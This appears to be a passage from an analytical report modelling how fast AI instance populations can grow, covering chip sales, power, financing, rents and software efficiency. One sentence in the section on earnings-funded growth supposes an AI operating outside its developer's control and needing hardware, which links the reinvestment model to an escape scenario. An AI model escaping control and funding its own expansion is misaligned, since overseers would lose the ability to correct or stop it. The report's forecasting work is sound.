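For data centres, the scarcest input is a fast power connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how soon a data centre gets power matters most. If a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States opens a year late, it loses more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. That is more than it would lose if the price of its electricity doubled.

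The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in this model, largely because major projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly restrict projects. Delays in the United States matter for the world total because Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there.

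### What the growth rates measure

| Quantity | Growth per year | r per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.19 | 7 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 9 months |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 times | 1.41 | 6 months |
| Computing capacity at 8-bit precision, in one year | 2.6 times | 0.96 | 9 months |
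| Agentic inference capacity, in the same year | 4.6 times | 1.53 | 5.5 months |

The first two rows measure the same thing over different periods. Epoch AI describes the rate of 3.3 as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every six to eight months. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia introduced the H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Excluding that surge lowers the rate to 2.5, which is probably the better starting point for a forecast.

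Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence for this, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recently started shipping its new Rubin chips, but its accounts for the quarter ending in July 2026 did not yet include sales of them.

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates shows the slowdown year by year:

| Year | Sold that year (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in sales | Total sold since 2022 (million) | Growth in total |
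| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.3 | | 0.3 | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6 times | 1.6 | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 times | 6.9 | 4.4 times |
| 2025 | about 13 | 2.5 times | about 20 | 2.9 times |

The early growth in the total is too high because the series leaves out chips sold before 2022.

Wider coverage probably inflates the long-run trend as well. Epoch AI has data for Nvidia from 2022, but for AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. It estimates that these three made up less than 10% of production at the beginning of 2024 and expects the effect on the trend to be minimal. In its table, however, they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, sales of all makers in the table grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while Nvidia's grew by a factor of 2.9. Part of that difference is real,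 since Google and Amazon gained on Nvidia.

The estimates for individual chips are also rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, and the figures for Amazon are the least certain. But a constant proportional error would not affect the growth rate, r.

### More chips or better chips

Most of the recent growth has come from more powerful chips rather than a larger number of them:

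| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 times |
| Their computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9 times |
| Their rated power draw | about 1.1 GW | 2.1 GW | 2.0 times |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the later quarter (1.03 million compared with 1.07 million), but those chips had 2.9 times as much total computing power as the earlier quarter's. Over that year the company moved from the H100 generation to Blackwell, whose B200 and B300 chips each count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. These chips join two processor dies in one package and hold more memory, so demand for wafers and memory grew faster than the number of chips.

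Chip shipments grow in steps, so a single quarter can be misleading. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so according to Epoch AI, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about half of what the whole industry sold in the third quarter of 2025. If the computing power shipped doubled every quarter, it would grow 16-fold in a year, but nothing in the longer record suggests that this is possible.

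### Stock and flow

The number of instances depends on the stock of chips, and sales add to that stock. Sales and the stock can grow at different rates for several years.

By Epoch AI's estimate, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the stock had tripled during the year. It therefore started the year at about 6.7 million and grew by 13.3 million. If annual additions grow 2.5 times a year from there, the stock develops as follows:

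| Year | Added (million) | Stock at the end of the year (million) | Growth of the stock | r per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.00 times | 1.10 |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.66 times | 0.98 |
| 2027 | 83 | 136 | 2.56 times | 0.94 |
| 2028 | 208 | 344 | 2.52 times | 0.93 |

The stock at first grows faster than the additions because it is small relative to them. Two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of 2025 were less than a year old. If G is this year's growth factor for the stock and g is the growth factor for additions, next year's growth factor is

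G_next = 1 + g × (1 − 1/G)

The term in brackets is the share of the current stock that arrived this year. With G = 3 and g = 2.5, the formula gives 1 + 2.5 × 2/3, or 2.67. Applying it repeatedly brings G down to 2.5, so in the long run the stock grows at the same rate as additions. The value for 2026 is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for computing capacity late that year.

For the same reason, the stock responds slowly to a fall in orders. If additions had stayed at 13.3 million a year after 2025, the stock would still have grown by 67% in 2026 and 40% in 2027. A forecaster who watched only the stock might not notice for some time that sales had stalled.

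### Chips that are not yet running and chips that no longer run

Chips are also sold before they are used. Nvidia and other sellers can record revenue before a cloud company takes delivery, for example when they sell to a server manufacturer. If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If they start two quarters after, about 12 million were.

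As long as growth is steady and the lag stays the same, operating chips grow at the same rate as chips sold. A lengthening lag reduces r. If power shortages had raised the lag from one quarter to two during 2026, the operating stock would have had only nine months' worth of growth that year, and grown by a factor of about 2.1 instead of 2.7. Falling installation times, like CoreWeave's in 2025, raise r. Both effects last only while the lag is changing.

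Retiring old chips has little effect on the stock at present growth rates. Epoch AI leaves it out because chips generally last several years (how many is disputed) and most of the stock is new. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If their owners scrapped them all by the end of 2026, the stock would then be 52 million instead of 53 million.

If chip sales grow steadily by a factor g each year and chips last L years, retirement reduces the stock by a fraction g^(−L). With g = 2.5 and a lifetime of five years, this is 1%. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.2 a year, the fraction would eventually rise to 40%, and many new chips would only replace old ones. During the transition, r would be lower than an estimate based on sales alone.

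### Memory bandwidth and the Inference Performance Index

An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed at 8-bit precision. It leaves out memory bandwidth and memory capacity, which often limit how many instances a chip can run. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI estimated the growth of bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch AI estimated how quickly buyers switched from one to the other. It assumed that the H200's share followed an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports that mass production began in mid-2024. Varying its assumptions about chip specifications gave a total bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

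If bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and arithmetic speed by 3.4, arithmetic speed eventually limits inference. Epoch AI notes that capacity can grow at close to the faster rate while bandwidth is the bottleneck, especially for long contexts. But in its model of Kimi K2.6, capacity grew at about the slower rate even for long contexts.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) estimates the world's inference capacity more directly, by combining chip sales with the Inference Performance Index. The index compares chips by how well they run models, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. For agents, inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power rose by a factor of 4.6/2.6, or about 1.8, in one year.

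The older measure misses differences in memory. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have the same 8-bit speed, so both count as 2.5 H100-equivalents. But a rack of 72 B200-type chips has 13.4 TB of memory, while a rack of B300-type chips has 20.7 TB. With Kimi K2.6's weights loaded, the B300 rack has room for 57% more contexts.

Links between chips matter for a similar reason. A group of eight B200-type chips would have about 1.5 TB of memory, and the weights of Kimi K2.6 would take up a third of it. If fast links let all 72 chips in a rack share one copy, the weights would take up only 4% of the rack's memory. Each chip would then have about 45% more room for contexts without any change to the chip itself.

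How much better a new chip is also depends on the task. In the SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek-R1, a B300 produced 1.8 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user received 50 tokens per second, but 5.4 times as many when both ran at their highest total output. Counting H100-equivalents gives a ratio of 2.5 in either case. Any single index depends on the mix of tasks used to calculate it, and growth in "agentic" capacity may be a poor guide to growth in capacity for short conversations.

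The rate of 4.6 may not last. It covers only one year, when many buyers were moving to large racks and chips with more memory, and some of the gains from that move happen only once. Spreading one copy of the weights across 72 chips instead of eight frees almost a third of the chips' memory, but using more than 72 can free only the 4% that the weights still occupy. Over several years, growth in inference capacity might therefore slow towards the growth rate of computing power, unless each new generation brings a similar improvement.

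If memory is in short supply, the number of H100-equivalents could even fall while the total room for contexts grows. The memory for 100 of the B200-type racks would fill only about 65 of the B300-type racks. Choosing the B300 type would give 35% fewer H100-equivalents but slightly more total room for Kimi K2.6's contexts. If memory is the scarcest input to chip production, as Li's estimate of agents assumes, the amount of memory shipped may be a better guide to the population of long-running agents than the number of H100-equivalents.

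### Older projections and what happened

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that power would be the first limit on large training runs through 2030, followed by chip production. Both have grown faster than it assumed.

Its power projection started from about 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023. Utilities and analysts expected data centres of all kinds to grow 10–30% a year, so it projected that AI data centres in the United States would reach about 30 GW by 2030, growing roughly 47% a year. On that path, they would have had about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025.

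The actual number was probably closer to 12 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold worldwide by about the end of 2025 had a total rated power of more than 10 GW. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double that. If 72% of the total was in the United States, the data centres there needed about 14 GW, or 12 GW without the cooling and power distribution that the 2024 figures left out. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, so the operating total was somewhat lower. Even so, AI power capacity seems to have been more than a year ahead of the projection.

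Chip production was also ahead of the projection, which allowed for 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. It assumed that one company could gather 10–40% of the world's supply, so the 100 million figure implies a world total of 250 million to 1 billion. In the stock-and-flow example, the stock passes the low end of that range in 2028.

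### How much power further growth would need

OpenAI used 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 13.3 million added worldwide in 2025 needed about 15 GW. The 2024 projection cites a long-run improvement in energy efficiency of 1.28 times a year. If this continues and additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, new power has to grow by a factor of 2.5/1.28, or about 1.95, each year:

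| Year | Added (million H100-equivalents) | Power per H100-equivalent | New power needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 1.1 kW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 33 | 0.9 kW | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 83 | 0.7 kW | 57 GW |

If the United States continues to receive 72% of the chips, it would need about 41 GW of new capacity for them in 2027. All its data centres, including those not used for AI, had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024.

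Efficiency may improve faster than the long-run trend. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the computing power per watt of chips sold rose by a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, the world would need 46 GW in 2027 instead of 57 GW, still three times as much as in 2025.

So far, the largest sites have grown faster than the required 1.95 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3 times a year. But growth in the record at one site is weak evidence of how quickly hundreds of others can get connections.

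The trend is very unlikely to last until 2030. If annual additions kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the stock would reach about 2.2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. These would need roughly 570 to 860 GW, depending on how fast efficiency improves, which is more than the 477 GW that US power plants produced on average in 2023.

Suppose instead that additions follow the trend through 2026, but that from 2027 the world can connect at most 29 GW of new AI capacity each year. Better efficiency would still let annual additions of computing power grow by a factor of 1.28 each year. The total stock would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 2027 and 1.4 in 2030, when it would reach about 310 million H100-equivalents, a seventh of what the trend would give. By then r would be about 0.34 per year, a doubling time of two years.

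## Paying for more hardware

More chips and power stations get built only if someone pays for them. Some of the money can come from the instances' work, because an operator can spend what customers pay for it on hardware to run more instances.

### Growth from earnings alone

Suppose the hardware for one instance costs k to buy, earns v a year and costs o a year to run. A fraction d of the hardware wears out each year, and the owner spends a share f of the surplus, v − o, on more of it. A population of N instances then pays for fN(v − o)/k new ones each year and loses dN to wear, so

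r = f(v − o)/k − d

Only the ratios to k matter, so r is the same whether the unit is an instance, a chip or a whole data centre. A chip is the most convenient unit because it has a market rent.

- **k, about $94,000.** Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans of $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will use, and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centres. That is about $45 per watt. A chip in a GB200 rack needs about 2,090 watts with its share of the other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimate assumes that Nvidia's systems cost as much per watt as Google's.
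- **v, about $59,000 a year.** In early September 2026 a B200 chip rented for $6.75 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, as 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported. The annual figure assumes that the chip never stands idle.
- **o, about $5,000 a year.** At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 30% extra for cooling, electricity costs $1,900. The other $3,000 is a guess at staff, repairs and insurance.
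- **d, 0.2 per year.** Anthropic's lease on the Google chips runs for five years.

If the owner reinvests the whole surplus, the growth rate r is 54,000/94,000 − 0.2, or 0.37 per year, and the population doubles in 22 months. If the owner reinvests half, r is 0.09 and the population doubles in eight years. With about 12 long-context instances of Kimi K2.6 per chip, each instance would cost about $7,900 and earn about $4,900 a year. An AI outside its developer's control would also need hardware to run on.

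The world's computing capacity recently grew at 0.96 per year, more than twice the higher of these two results. Assuming a constant d somewhat understates r when most of the chips in the stock are new. If every chip lasted exactly five years, r would be 0.53 with full reinvestment, still well below 0.96.

The result depends heavily on the rent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX had been charging $15–$15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips and in November cut the price to $10–$12, about what its largest customers already paid.

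| Rent per chip-hour | r, whole surplus reinvested | r, half reinvested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6.75 (Ornn, early September) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| $11 (SpaceX, after the cut) | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| $15 (SpaceX, before the cut) | 1.14 | 0.47 |

At $15 an hour, a chip would earn back its price in about nine months, and rent alone could fund faster growth in the stock of chips than has occurred. But AI developers pay much of this rent with investors' money, so a high rent does not show that customers are paying for the growth.

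Revenue from customers is a better test. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. The industry's entire revenue would have covered less than a fifth of that spending, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

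The comparison is a little unfair, because the revenue figure leaves out what companies earn by using some of the hardware to choose posts and adverts for social media. Still, most of the money for new hardware probably comes from lenders, shareholders and the other businesses of large technology companies. According to Epoch AI, the cloud companies that lead AI investment now spend most of their operating profits on it.

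### Borrowing

Anthropic could not have funded its growth from earnings alone. Epoch AI cites a projection from December 2025 that the company would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. A loss leaves no surplus to reinvest, so the formula gives a negative r. Yet Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

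The loan for the Google chips shows how a company can get hardware so far ahead of its earnings. A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. (The lenders without protection are also last in line for repayment, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference.)

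To include borrowing in the model, suppose that lenders always finance a share b of the hardware at an interest rate i. The owner's own money then has to cover only 1 − b of each purchase, and

r = [f(v − o − ibk)/k − d] / (1 − b)

With the September rent, full reinvestment and 5.75% interest, r reaches 0.96 when b is about 0.65. So if lenders provide about two-thirds of the money, a population that could double in 22 months without borrowing could grow as fast as the world's computing capacity.

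Borrowing also makes growth more sensitive to rents. If the rent in this example fell by 40%, r would drop from 0.96 to 0.25.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' growth. Anthropic announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly the whole amount. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by the end of 2028, which would cost about $900 billion at $45 per watt.

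That conclusion dates from August 2026, and conditions have worsened since. By December, rising financing costs were reducing AI companies' demand for Nvidia's chips, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Developers have also already committed a lot of future revenue. Parekh reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus listed computing costs of up to $750 billion over the coming years, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

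### What happens to earnings as the population grows

The model so far holds v constant. In practice, the first instances take the work that customers will pay most for. Later instances must do less valuable work or charge less to compete for the same jobs.

A standard demand curve gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose customers buy an amount of work proportional to A/p^ε, where p is the price, A is the size of the market and ε is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. If prices adjust until every instance has work, earnings per instance grow at

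g_v = (g_A − r)/ε

where g_A is the growth rate of the market at a fixed price.

If ε = 2 and the market does not grow, each doubling of the population cuts v by 29%. In the September example with full reinvestment and no debt, r would fall from 0.37 to 0.19 after one doubling, and the population would stop growing at about six times its starting size. Customers' budgets set this carrying capacity, which would exist even if chips were unlimited.

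If the market grows as fast as the population, v stays constant. That can happen when better models take on new kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, to $105 billion a year. Josh You and Bye suggest that this acceleration began when coding agents became good enough for much wider use, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

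Anthropic's earnings per dollar of compute also seem to have risen while its hardware multiplied. In 2025 it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and earned $4.5 billion, or $0.66 per dollar. By mid-2026 it was earning $65 billion and spending about $40 billion at annual rates, or $1.60 per dollar. The comparison is loose because the later figures extrapolate from short periods, but the change is large.

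A falling price per token doesn't necessarily reduce v either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November 2026 while B200 rents rose by 48%. If a chip produces more tokens per hour, it can earn more even at a lower price per token. Lower prices also make new uses worth paying for.

How long this can last is uncertain. Revenue might grow in bursts, one for each new ability, with a slowdown after each. If revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI does a large part of the world's paid work.

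### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A single developer can grow faster than the world's hardware by renting chips that others would have used. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company's computing power grew even faster, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over those two years, about 17-fold.

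The same source estimates how much computing hardware the five largest developers were using in December 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
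| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, models for video or biology, and recommendation systems. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their main AI laboratories use only part of it.

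In the accounting identity, g_s is the growth rate of a developer's share of the world's hardware. If a developer's hardware quadruples in a year when the world's stock triples, its r is 1.39, of which 1.10 comes from the growth of the stock and 0.29 from the developer's rising share. Across all models' instances, much of the 0.29 cancels out, because another developer's share has to fall. The combined share used for language models rises only when chips move to them from other work.

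A share s that grows at a constant rate reaches 100% after

ln(1/s) / g_s

years. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and would run out of room after 5.6. If the world's capacity grew 2.6 times a year, the most recent measured rate, they would run out after 3.7 years. All five developers in the table had about 38% between them, and at those rates they would run out in little more than two.

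Two companies are unlikely to use every AI chip in the world, so the slowdown would begin earlier. OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year in 2024 and 2025.

### When the room runs out

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's total does too. Epoch AI argues that this would require spending on AI hardware to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. But by its own figure, AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, buying four times as much computing power takes 4/1.3, or about 3.1, times as much money, so spending would have to roughly triple each year.

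| Year | Spending grows 1.7 times a year | Spending doubles each year | Spending grows 3.1 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $4 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $8 trillion | $29 trillion |

Since $1 trillion is about 3% of US output, the last figure is not far below the size of the US economy today. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has started to accelerate the economy dramatically by then.

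In the first column, the largest cloud companies keep increasing their investment by about 70% a year, as they have recently. With chips improving by 30% a year, each year's investment would buy about 2.2 times as much computing power as the previous year's. In the long run, the developers' r from hardware would be 0.79 instead of 1.39, so the doubling time would be ten and a half months instead of six.

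Even that trend may be hard to sustain, because cloud companies already invest so much of their profit. But if spending stayed at $1 trillion a year, better chips would still let buyers add more computing power each year than the year before.

### Evidence of shortage

For most of 2026, demand for computing power exceeded supply. GPU rents rose by about 30% early in the year, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025, for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. In April, Axios put the largest cloud companies' AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion and judged that this was still too little to meet demand (*AI's compute wars*, 2026).

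Older chips became more expensive too. The rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 in early September because companies that could not get newer chips turned to it. That month, Martin (2026) reported in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia expected production to fall roughly $100 billion short of what customers would need the next year.

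Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the chips' capacity. To see how far demand could go, Epoch AI looked at heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With very long contexts, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 500 million per second.

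The upper figure is probably far too high, since it is based on the assumption that 14 million people typically use as much as the spending limit at one rich company allows. By Li's measure, capacity for running agents also grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, which narrows the gap with demand but does not close it.

### Evidence of slack

In November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of the report by Cailian Press (财联社). Hourly rents on Ornn's index had fallen less, by 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and by 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200 since early November.

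Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX, which offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also reports that some start-ups were quietly trying to find others to take over servers they had committed to rent.

Several simultaneous events had different implications for r. New US export rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so more chips became available in the United States. This moves hardware between users without adding to the world's stock. Delays in building data centres left buyers with nowhere to put new servers, which is still a physical limit. Only the higher cost of borrowing and weaker orders from customers point to money as the limit.

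Rents were also falling from a very high level, and even after the drop, a B200 cost 48% more to rent in late November than in late August. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. H100 rents were up almost 60% on the year, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), although some analysts thought this might reflect tight credit.

The evidence therefore suggests a cooling market more than a general glut. The fall in multi-year rents is the most worrying part, because a buyer needs several years of rent to pay for a chip. Supply is also about to grow. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

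### When servers stand unsold

If usable servers have power but no paying customers, demand limits the population. More chips would increase the hardware stock H but reduce the share s in use, so the number of instances would stay the same. Faster copying would not raise it either.

Servers are unlikely to stay idle for long, however, because an owner who has already paid for a chip gains from any rent above its running cost. In the September example, the running cost is $5,000 a year, or $0.57 an hour. To justify buying a new chip, the rent must also cover wear of $18,800 a year and interest of about $5,400 at 5.75%, which brings the total to $3.33 an hour.

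Between those two prices, owners would keep running their existing chips but have little reason to buy more. Weak demand would then limit the population mainly by reducing chip orders, and growth in the number of instances would slow over the following years.

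## Software efficiency, larger models and the combined growth rate

Better software raises e in the accounting identity by letting installed chips run more instances. Larger models and longer contexts raise c, the need per instance, so the same chips run fewer instances. Both e and c have recently changed about as fast as the hardware stock, so r depends heavily on which of them applies to a given population.

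### How the same chips run more instances

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT divide the improvements into those that reduce the number of weights a model uses per token and those that reduce the cost of running each weight.

Developers can get the same ability from fewer weights by overtraining a small model, or training it on much more data than would be best for the training budget alone. They can also distil a large model by training a small one on its outputs. Both methods use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

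Lower precision means storing each weight in fewer bits. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight and would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits. In the earlier example, a 72-chip rack could run about 860 coding agents with contexts of 119,000 tokens. With 16-bit weights, it could run only about 500. Halving the KV cache would raise the number from about 860 to about 1,700, a larger gain than any further compression of the weights would give.

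Speculative decoding uses time that chips would otherwise spend waiting for data. The large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass, so it reads its weights once for all of them instead of once per token. The gain shrinks in large batches, where arithmetic capacity is already scarce and checking rejected drafts wastes some of it.

Better scheduling also helps. With continuous batching, for example, a new request joins a batch as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. Gundlach and colleagues count scheduling and lower precision as algorithmic progress, even though neither necessarily reduces the number of operations per token.

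### Falling prices and rising efficiency

AI companies rarely publish how much compute their models use, so most estimates of efficiency start from prices. The price of a task is

price = m × h × w

where w is the compute that the task takes, h is the cost of a unit of compute and m is the provider's markup. Only a fall in w lets the same chips do more work. Competition reduces m. Better chips reduce h, but the hardware stock already includes them.

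Markups can change quickly. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models once cost 83 times as much per token as other models. Two quarters later, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was 0.51. Software is unlikely to have become 160 times as efficient in six months, so most of the fall probably came from lower markups and a cheaper mix of models.

In 2025 Epoch AI measured how fast the price of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks was falling. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

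Epoch AI's later estimate is lower. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004.

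Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. The price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate the fall in w from the other two. They calculated the cost of running each benchmark from the number of tokens and archived prices, and estimated that the cost for models with the same score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

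To remove the effect of markups, they repeated the calculation with open models only. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, the factor was 4.6 a year. Dividing by the improvement in chips left 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The same calculation on a mathematics benchmark gave 3.3.

The correction for chips may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which assumes the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, but the source they cite describes a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5.

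The choice of models affects the estimate more. The estimate of 3.2 covers only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score. With all open models included, the factor for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean no progress, though the interval of 0.4 to 1.7 is wide. The 3.2 figure therefore applies to operators who switch to the most efficient model available.

For those operators, a factor of about three is plausible. Roodman and Bye's factor is 4.7 two years after an ability first appears, when most of the premium should be gone. Dividing that by 1.3 to account for better chips gives 3.6. *The Price of Progress* uses some of the same benchmark data, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

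*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate for training, in which the compute needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size changes with the square root of training compute, so each year's models would need 4 to 8 times fewer weights for the same ability.

Prices fall more slowly across the whole market than among the cheapest models. Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores in *The Price of Intelligence*. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell at a continuous rate of 0.51 per year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year. Almost all of this decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, since the price of any one model barely changed.

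Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Chip rents rose by about 30% early that year, so efficiency may still have improved by a similar amount without lowering prices. Zhu also found no reliable evidence that the price per completed task fell, but the data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

| Measure | Annual fall | Continuous rate per year |
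| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per token to match an earlier score (Epoch AI, 2025) | 9 to 900 times | 2.2–6.8 |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Roodman) | 13 times | 2.56 |
| Cost of a benchmark at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times | 1.6–2.3 |
| The same for open models, after removing chip improvements | 3.2 times | 1.17 |
| List price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | 1.7 times | 0.51 |

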